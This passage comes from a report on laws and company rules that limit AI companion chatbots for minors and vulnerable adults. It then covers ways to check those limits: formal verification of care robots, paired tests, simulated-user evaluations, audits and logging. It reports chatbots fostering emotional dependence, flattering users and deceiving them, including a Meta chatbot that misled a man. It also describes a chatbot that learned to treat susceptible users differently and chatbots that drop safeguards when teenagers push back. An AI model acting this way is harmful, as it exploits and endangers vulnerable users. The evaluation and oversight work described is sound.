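Much of the opposition to New York's law concerns its wording. The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child who has confided in it, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A regulator might regard this as kindness or as illegal flattery. This uncertainty matters for autism therapy, where robots routinely praise a child for copying a movement or waiting for a turn. Specific praise for something the child has done is probably legal, but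 the law does not guarantee it.

The law also applies to features that produce forbidden behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. The Forum is unsure whether one unexpected sentence could make a company liable. If each flattering message counted as a violation, a thousand of them could in theory cost a company $25 million. Companies might respond by making chatbots curt with children or by blocking children altogether, which would hurt children who use chatbots to practise conversation or get started on schoolwork.

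The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover tutoring, reading and accessibility tools that don't pose the dangers of AI companions. The final law exempts some single-purpose tools, but an accessibility app that helps a teenager put thoughts into words may not qualify, because it has to respond on any topic. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has warned that companies may have to restrict homework help and coding assistants.

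Ambrose argues that vague definitions of harm and a focus on sycophancy and "addiction" will not protect children, and that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. She would concentrate on parental controls, responses to suicidal thoughts and clear standards for professional services. These measures are easier to define, but they would still allow a chatbot to tell a child "I missed you".

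Tech:NYC also argues that the vague language raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. The argument has some force, because a ban on "personal opinions" restricts what a chatbot may express, and it applies to adults as well until they prove their age. Supporters can reply that the law regulates the design of a product and that a machine has no opinions to suppress. The courts have not settled the matter. Early in a lawsuit against Character.AI's owner, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

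Some of the restrictions are easier to defend in court than others. A ban on AI systems claiming to be human prohibits a plain falsehood, and nobody in this debate defends promoting suicide. The bans on opinions, flattery and unprompted questions about feelings are the vaguest and the most open to legal challenge, and a court could strike them down while leaving the rest in place.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI allow minors to do

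OpenAI's rules for its teen version of ChatGPT, described earlier, already overlap with New York's on romantic language, claims of feeling and friendship. They differ on memory. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let a parent switch off memory, set quiet hours and keep a teenager's conversations out of model training, but parents had to choose these settings. From January, New York's rule on personal disclosures will apply whether or not a parent has done anything.

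Character.AI has gone further than most of the laws require by ending open-ended chat for users it identifies as under 18. In November 2025 it began offering them "Stories", guided fiction in which the user makes choices. The change limits what the system can do, much as Kiwi's list of levels and hints did, and gives teenagers fewer opportunities to confide in a character.

Company rules can change faster than laws, which is useful when researchers discover a new danger, but companies can also drop them. Character.AI is looking for a buyer, and a new owner could restore open-ended chat wherever the law permits it. New York's attorney general can sue over a restricted feature, but a parent cannot easily enforce a company's description of how its chatbot should behave.

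### Protections that stop at 18

An adult with an intellectual disability may be misled as easily as a teenager by a claim of friendship, but most of the new protections end once a company knows that the user is an adult.

| Protection | Does it reach an adult with a cognitive impairment? |
|---|---|
| AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerability | Yes, if the system exploits a disability or age and significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
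| KIDS Act limits on relationships and memory | No, once the provider has established that the user is over 18 |
| New York's twelve features | Only until an approved check shows that the user is an adult |
| Notice that the user is talking with AI | Yes, in all twelve states, though the conditions vary |
| Ban on claiming to be human | In Washington |
| Crisis referral | Yes, in all twelve states |
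| OpenAI's and Character.AI's rules for teenagers | No, unless the company takes the adult for a minor |

The protections that cover adults are often written for an ordinary user. SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human. Someone with dementia may make that mistake when a reasonable person would not. By contrast, New York's test of deception for minors expressly includes "credulous and unthinking" ones, but there is no equivalent for adults.

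A notice may also do little for someone who forgets it. The notice at the start of Thongbue Wongbandue's chat did not stop him from setting out to meet "Big sis Billie". Washington's rule would have helped more, because it forbids a chatbot to claim it is human. New York's law would not have applied, because he lived in New Jersey, and an age check would have ended its protection anyway.

General consumer law offers some protection where more specific laws do not. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. These laws have no age limit, but they are usually enforced after the harm has happened, and a court has to decide what counts as deception.

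Legislators could extend the protections without asking anyone for a diagnosis. They could apply the rules against deception to every user, as Washington has done with its ban on AI systems claiming to be human. Where a rule removes something adults may want, such as memory or a warm manner, they could require companies to offer the restricted version to any adult who chooses it. New York comes close to this by accident, because an adult who never proves their age keeps the restrictions. But a company may be able to establish that someone is an adult without asking them, and the law gives that person no right to stay in the restricted version.

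## How to check that the limits hold

A legal or technical limit is of little use if nobody can tell when a system breaks it. Designers and auditors can look for breaches in four ways, each of which can miss breaches that another would catch. This section illustrates them with a rule from the sample specification for a reminder robot: after a woman with dementia refuses twice, the robot stops prompting her and tells an agreed contact.

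| Check | How it applies to the refusal rule | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis before release | Software works through every sequence of prompts and refusals in a model of the robot | The robot's rules never permit a third prompt in that model | Refusals the robot does not recognise |
| Tests with simulated users | Simulated people refuse in many different ways | The robot can fail, and in which situations | Behaviour that the simulated people do not show |
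| Monitoring in use | The robot logs its prompts and the refusals it registers | Whether it broke the rule with this woman, as far as its sensors can tell | Anything outside the log |
| Outcomes over months | Carers or researchers track her distress, medicine and health | Whether she is better or worse off | The cause, unless there is a fair comparison |

### Proving a rule for a small robot

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a stated requirement. In model checking, a common form of it, a program explores every sequence of events that a model of the system allows and looks for one that breaks the requirement.

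In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) applied model checking to Care-O-bot, a home robot with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. The robot worked in an ordinary English house that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. It made its main decisions using 31 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do these things". Under one rule, the robot lowered its tray if the tray was raised and empty.

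The researchers translated the rules into a model and added a simple model of the person in the house. Each hour from noon to 9 p.m., this person could do one of six things, such as watch television, send the robot to the kitchen or do nothing. The researchers then wrote four requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One concerned medicine due at 5 p.m.:

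always (if it is 5 p.m., then eventually the robot believes that medicine is due)

The model checker examined 302,160 states in about ten seconds and found no violation. The other three requirements also held: the robot goes to the kitchen when told to, goes to the sofa when told to, and offers to join someone who has been watching television.

Webster and colleagues then made their model of the person more realistic, using sensor records of someone who lived in the house for four and a half days. The most detailed version had 133 combinations of overlapping activities and more than four million states. Each of the four requirements took about 15 minutes to check, and all of them held.

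In these proofs, the medicine requirement shows only that the robot comes to believe medicine is due, not that the person hears a reminder or takes a tablet. The model also assumes that the sensors are always right. In the original model, the person always accepted the robot's offer to watch television together, so a rule about refusals would pass without being tested. Reviewers should therefore check that the simulated person can do the thing the limit is about, such as refusing an offer.

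Care-O-bot's rules were fixed, but the same method can check a robot that adapts within narrow bounds. The reminder robot may use five volume settings, 20 sentences and, if it moves reminders in five-minute steps, 13 times of day. That makes 1,300 combinations, and a model checker can test the refusal rule in all of them. If the rule holds in every one, nothing the robot learns within those bounds can break it, so nobody has to repeat the proof each time the robot adapts.

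Some risks depend on how a particular person behaves, so designers cannot settle them in advance. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe a robot that helps someone put on a garment such as a jacket. Their model has ten stages, including dressing, a possible snag, recovery and giving up, with a probability for each move between stages. Software works out formulas for the overall risks beforehand. During use, the robot updates the probabilities and puts them into the formulas, which is much faster than repeating the analysis. Each update combines the original estimate with what the robot has observed:

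new estimate = c / (c + k) × original estimate + k / (c + k) × average of k observations

The constant c sets how much weight the original estimate gets in the average, and recent observations count for more than older ones. Suppose the original chance of a snag is 10 per cent, c is 10, and the sleeve snags on five of the next ten attempts. If all ten count equally, the new estimate is 30 per cent. One of the robot's limits is that the chance of having to give up must stay below 10 per cent. If the new estimates push it higher, the robot slows down, uses less force or stops.

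Rafiq and colleagues evaluated this part of the system by calculation rather than with people, and their model leaves out the physical details of the robot's movements. The formulas also need checking, because one simplified formula in the paper gives a negative probability for some inputs, such as a 0.9 chance of detecting a snag and a 0.5 chance of continuing to monitor it without acting.

### Why the proof stops at open conversation

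A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a method that can only feed in text and examine the output may, in the worst case, have to try every message. Verification becomes practical when the inputs follow a structure that software can describe compactly, but ordinary conversation does not follow one. Model size is another obstacle, because many current tools handle only fairly small and simple neural networks, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

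Deciding what to prove would still be a problem with faster computers. The rule "no third prompt" is clear if the woman refuses by pressing a button. But in conversation, she might say "later, dear" or change the subject, and the robot might prompt her again by remarking that her daughter would be pleased. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful output, but a classifier or a human moderator has to judge which outputs are harmful. If the classifier misses emotional pressure, the bound won't account for it. *BEAVER* (2025) verifies narrower properties of five open-weight models, such as whether they leak private information or produce toxic language.

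Designers can still prove things about the ordinary software around a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check logical rules while a system runs, taking only milliseconds per rule. A monitor could block medicine reminders once the system has recorded two refusals, whatever the language model writes. Designers would have to rely on testing to check whether the system recognises a refusal or a disguised reminder.

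### Paired tests

In a paired test, two simulated users say the same thing and differ only in a sign of vulnerability. To test the refusal rule, both could say "No, I don't want it" twice, while only one has a profile that mentions memory loss. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so testers have to repeat both versions many times. If the robot continues prompting after the refusals more often when the profile mentions memory loss, the profile is the likely cause.

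Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, used this method to test how chatbots change their advice when a user mentions being autistic. They wrote dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home to rest, based on 12 stereotypes of autism, and used language models to turn these into 120 scenarios for each stereotype. They gave every scenario to each of six models ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. They also tested statements of the stereotyped traits themselves, for a total of 345,000 responses.

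Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest change was in advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining them 74.4 per cent of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5 per cent of the time otherwise. Across the six models, advice to decline became about 2.4 times as common. Most models also recommended staying home from a date and choosing something familiar over something new more often.

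All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The comparison messages contained no self-description, so part of the change could come from mentioning any personal fact. A third version of the messages with an irrelevant fact, such as being left-handed, would test for that.

People may mention their autism precisely to get different advice, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. When Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising or worried that it would keep people from meeting their social needs. A paired test misses a system that treats everyone equally badly. A robot that prompts both women five times after they refuse would show no difference, so testers also need to count how often a system breaks the rule.

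### Simulated teenagers who push back

The pair can also differ in what the user does next. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran each conversation up to a decision point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply from a simulated teenager. For example, the teenager accepts the chatbot's suggestion to talk to a parent in one copy and declines it in another.

Clinicians wrote the 106 starting scenarios, which covered urgent danger, health advice and relationships with the AI. These were expanded into 983 versions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Each conversation had up to 20 exchanges. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot was told that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored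 each conversation on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

The overall failure rate was 43.3 per cent without the instruction and 24.9 per cent with it. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not shares of conversations. With the instruction, the rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The failure rate on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, though many of the improved replies met the criterion only partly. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent.

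Failures in the copied conversations depended on how the teenager reacted. The table gives the rise in failures compared with conversations in which the teenager went along with the chatbot.

| What the teenager did | Type of failure | Rise without the instruction, in percentage points | Rise with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed back on a limit | Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Pushed back on a limit | Mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
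| Pushed back on a limit | Advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Declined outside help | Emotional dependence | 17.6 | 1.6 |

A test that stops after the chatbot's first safe answer would miss these failures. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots write before they reply. When a chatbot noted a risk in its reasoning but did not plan everything the criterion required, 58 per cent of the replies failed, only slightly fewer than the 66 per cent that failed when it missed the risk. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused that step.

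The refusal rule requires the reminder robot to give way in much the same way. Giving way is right when someone declines a drink, but it may be wrong when a teenager who is thinking about self-harm declines to tell anyone. Before testers score the system's replies, they therefore have to decide which refusals it should respect.

The scoring was fairly reliable. In 30 conversations that clinicians also scored, the automated judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of decisions, but most of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied. On the quality of replies, the agreement score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Mock and colleagues accessed the chatbots through programming interfaces and used their own approximation of a company's instructions for teenagers, so the results do not show how well a finished product with parental controls works.

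Testing the products themselves fills part of this gap. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three consumer apps using profiles of vulnerable users. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but fostered dependency. They also found that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content, and that Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young users but raised concerns.

Longer conversations may bring out other failures. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a test that generates 1,300 role-play dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, so that testers can compare how often a companion becomes unsafe at each length. The simulated user applies pressure on a chosen topic, and the companion is not told what is being tested. Seven turns are still very few compared with months of daily use.

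### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too similarly to one another and showed too little frustration, so the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that the errors were concentrated among real shoppers who did not buy. If simulators are generally poor at imitating people who say no, testing with them is a weak way to check a rule about refusals.

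Simulations of children have had limited checks, mostly by adults. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three annotators judged 100 questions from a simulated child aged 7 to 11. They rated 70 per cent clearly childlike, 26 per cent slightly off and 4 per cent not childlike. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager that Mock and colleagues used "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked it.

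Dementia is harder to imitate. *DemMA* (2026) points out that simulated patients are usually designed to keep a consistent character, which leaves too little room for repetition, contradictory memories and confusion about time. Developers may make this worse by choosing a simulator for its coherence. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) selected one partly because it stayed coherent and rarely refused to discuss sensitive subjects. A simulator that keeps refusing is useless for such tests, but one chosen for coherence is poorly suited to imitating a person with dementia, who may contradict herself within a minute.

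In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) asked 14 dementia-care experts to play the carer of a simulated person with Alzheimer's disease during tasks such as dressing or taking medicine. Over 112 turns, the experts found the behaviour moderately to highly plausible, but the simulated person sometimes lost track of the task or behaved in ways that did not fit the care setting. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), five graduate students judged simulated patients with cognitive impairment and largely agreed with one another. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but real patients may not behave this way.

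The autism test by Wohn and colleagues added one sentence to a message and did not try to imitate autistic people. It therefore shows how models respond to the autism label, but not how they would respond to someone who writes very literally or returns to one subject for an hour.

Simulated users are least useful for measuring benefits. *ChatWise* (2025) tested a chatbot for cognitive support on simulated older adults, and a language model judged how well they listened, how fluently they spoke and whether they made sense. Such a test may help developers compare two versions of a chatbot, but it cannot show that a real person's memory improved.

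Designers can use simulated users to find failures but should not rely on them to estimate how often failures happen. If a robot pressures a plausible simulated user, it could pressure a real one, and designers should fix it. If the robot passes, they still need to test it under supervision with a few real people who have agreed to take part. Autistic people, teenagers and carers could also rewrite simulated dialogue that sounds unrealistic.

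### Why random audits miss concentrated harm

A company could instead read a random sample of real conversations. This works poorly when the harm falls on a few people, as it did with the simulated therapy chatbot that learned to treat susceptible users differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, 90 per cent of their conversations are harmful, and everyone else's are fine. Then 1.8 per cent of all conversations are harmful (0.02 × 0.9), and the chance that 100 random conversations, one per user, include no harmful ones is

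(1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

| Sample, one conversation per user | Harmful conversations expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random users | 1.8 | 16% |
| 300 random users | 5.4 | 0.4% |
| 100 users, of whom a fifth are susceptible | 18 | Almost zero |
| 100 susceptible users | 90 | Almost zero |

A larger random sample will usually include some harm, but the auditor may still misread it. Five bad conversations out of 300 look like occasional errors in a system that works 98 per cent of the time. The auditor has to look at several conversations from each affected user to see that the same people are harmed repeatedly. The independent audits California will require for children's chatbots could also miss this pattern if auditors sample only at random.

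The third row of the table shows that auditors do not need to know who is susceptible. They could sample people who have repeatedly refused something, asked whether the chatbot is real or sharply increased their use. Even if only one in five of these people were susceptible, the sample would contain about ten times as many harmful conversations as a random one. Auditors would not have to infer a diagnosis, but strangers would still be reading private conversations.

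If a system passes all of 300 independent tests, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A system that fails with probability p passes all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent.

This bound applies only to the kinds of users and situations tested. If the 300 conversations came from random users, a failure rate just below 1 per cent could still mean that 2 per cent of users are harmed in almost half their conversations. A claim about people with dementia requires 300 tests with people with dementia. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one refusal provide much less evidence than refusals in 300 different situations.

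### What to log and what to leave out

For the refusal rule, a useful log can be short:

- the time of each prompt, the task and which of the 20 sentences the robot used
- each refusal the robot registered, and whether it came from a word, a button or a gesture
- when the robot told the contact, and when the contact responded
- the software version, the current settings and every change to them

This log can show a clear breach, such as a third prompt after two registered refusals, but it omits any refusal the robot failed to detect. Suppose the woman refuses twice on 50 occasions and the robot detects each refusal 80 per cent of the time. It detects both refusals on only about 32 occasions (50 × 0.8²). On the other 18 it may prompt her again, and the log will show no breach. Someone therefore has to compare the log with what happens, for example by sitting with her during reminders for a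 few days.

Continuous video would catch more mistakes, but it would also record her being confused, undressed or upset, and she may not remember agreeing to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strong limits on recording. They recommend processing data on the device, storing summaries instead of raw data, keeping data only briefly, and showing people what the system senses and who can see it. To check the refusal rule, the short log and occasional observation with her agreement are probably enough. A robot that dresses someone could justify more detailed sensor records, because a fault can injure the person.

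The choice is harder for chatbots, because auditors need to examine the text itself. A company could use software to count the warning signs in each conversation, then keep the counts and delete the text. That protects privacy, but nobody can later check whether the software was right. Reporters could establish what a Meta chatbot had told Thongbue Wongbandue only because the full transcript survived. One compromise is to keep the text for a few months and let only the user, or someone with legal authority to act for them, release it. Company staff could open it only with that permission or after a serious warning sign, and the system would record each time they did.

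### When to retest and when to roll back

A system that passed its tests can change afterwards. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that home robots may learn behaviour they did not have when they entered the home. Designers should therefore repeat the relevant tests after a change to any of these:

- the language model, its instructions or the software that recognises speech
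- the rules, the reward or the bounds on adaptation
- the kinds of information in the user model
- the user's condition or home, such as a move into residential care

A robot that learns continuously has no obvious moment when it is updated, so its designers could retest it on fixed dates and also whenever it has changed by half the total amount allowed. If another company hosts the language model, the designers should insist on a fixed version or run a small set of tests every day, because the host could change the model without warning.

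Rechecking a small set of rules takes fairly little work. Researchers first modelled Care-O-bot's behaviour by hand, and *CRutoN*, by Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, later introduced a tool to automate the verification. Testing conversations takes more work. Testers should repeat old scenarios to compare versions, and add new ones in case developers have tuned the system to the old ones. Small declines are hard to detect. By the usual rule of thumb, testers need about 2,400 conversations with each version to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent. They should also report results separately for each group of users.

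The evidence needed for a rollback should depend on how clear and serious the problem is. One confirmed breach of a hard limit, such as a third prompt after two registered refusals, is enough. For an ambiguous sign, such as a week in which the woman seems more upset, it is better to pause adaptation and have someone find out why. If an update fails its tests with simulated users who have dementia, the company should not release it to people with dementia, even if the average result has improved.

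Rollback also has to undo the change that caused the failure. If new speech-recognition software no longer recognizes the woman's "no", the company has to restore the earlier software, because restoring the old volume and reminder times will not help. It then has to test the refusal rule again before the robot resumes reminders.

### Measuring outcomes over months

The refusal rule is meant to spare the woman pressure without leaving her untreated. To check this, someone has to record how many tablets she takes, how often reminders upset her, and whether she has more falls or hospital visits. They should also record how long the contact takes to respond and how often anyone switches the robot off.

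Comparing a person with dementia before and after a robot starts following the rule is misleading, because dementia usually gets worse whatever the robot does. Researchers could introduce the rule in different homes at different times, in random order, and compare homes that have it with homes still waiting for it. They would need many homes to detect a modest effect. A single family cannot run such a trial, but it can notice a sudden change and ask a nurse to look into it.

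Outcomes can reveal problems that the other three checks miss. Suppose the robot stops after every second refusal and always tells the woman's daughter, who gets 40 messages a month and no longer reads them. The rule passes the proof and the tests, and the log shows no breach, yet the woman goes without her tablets and nobody asks why. The family and the nurse would have to fix this by agreeing on which refusals need a reply and who will answer them, since changing the robot's limits would not help.
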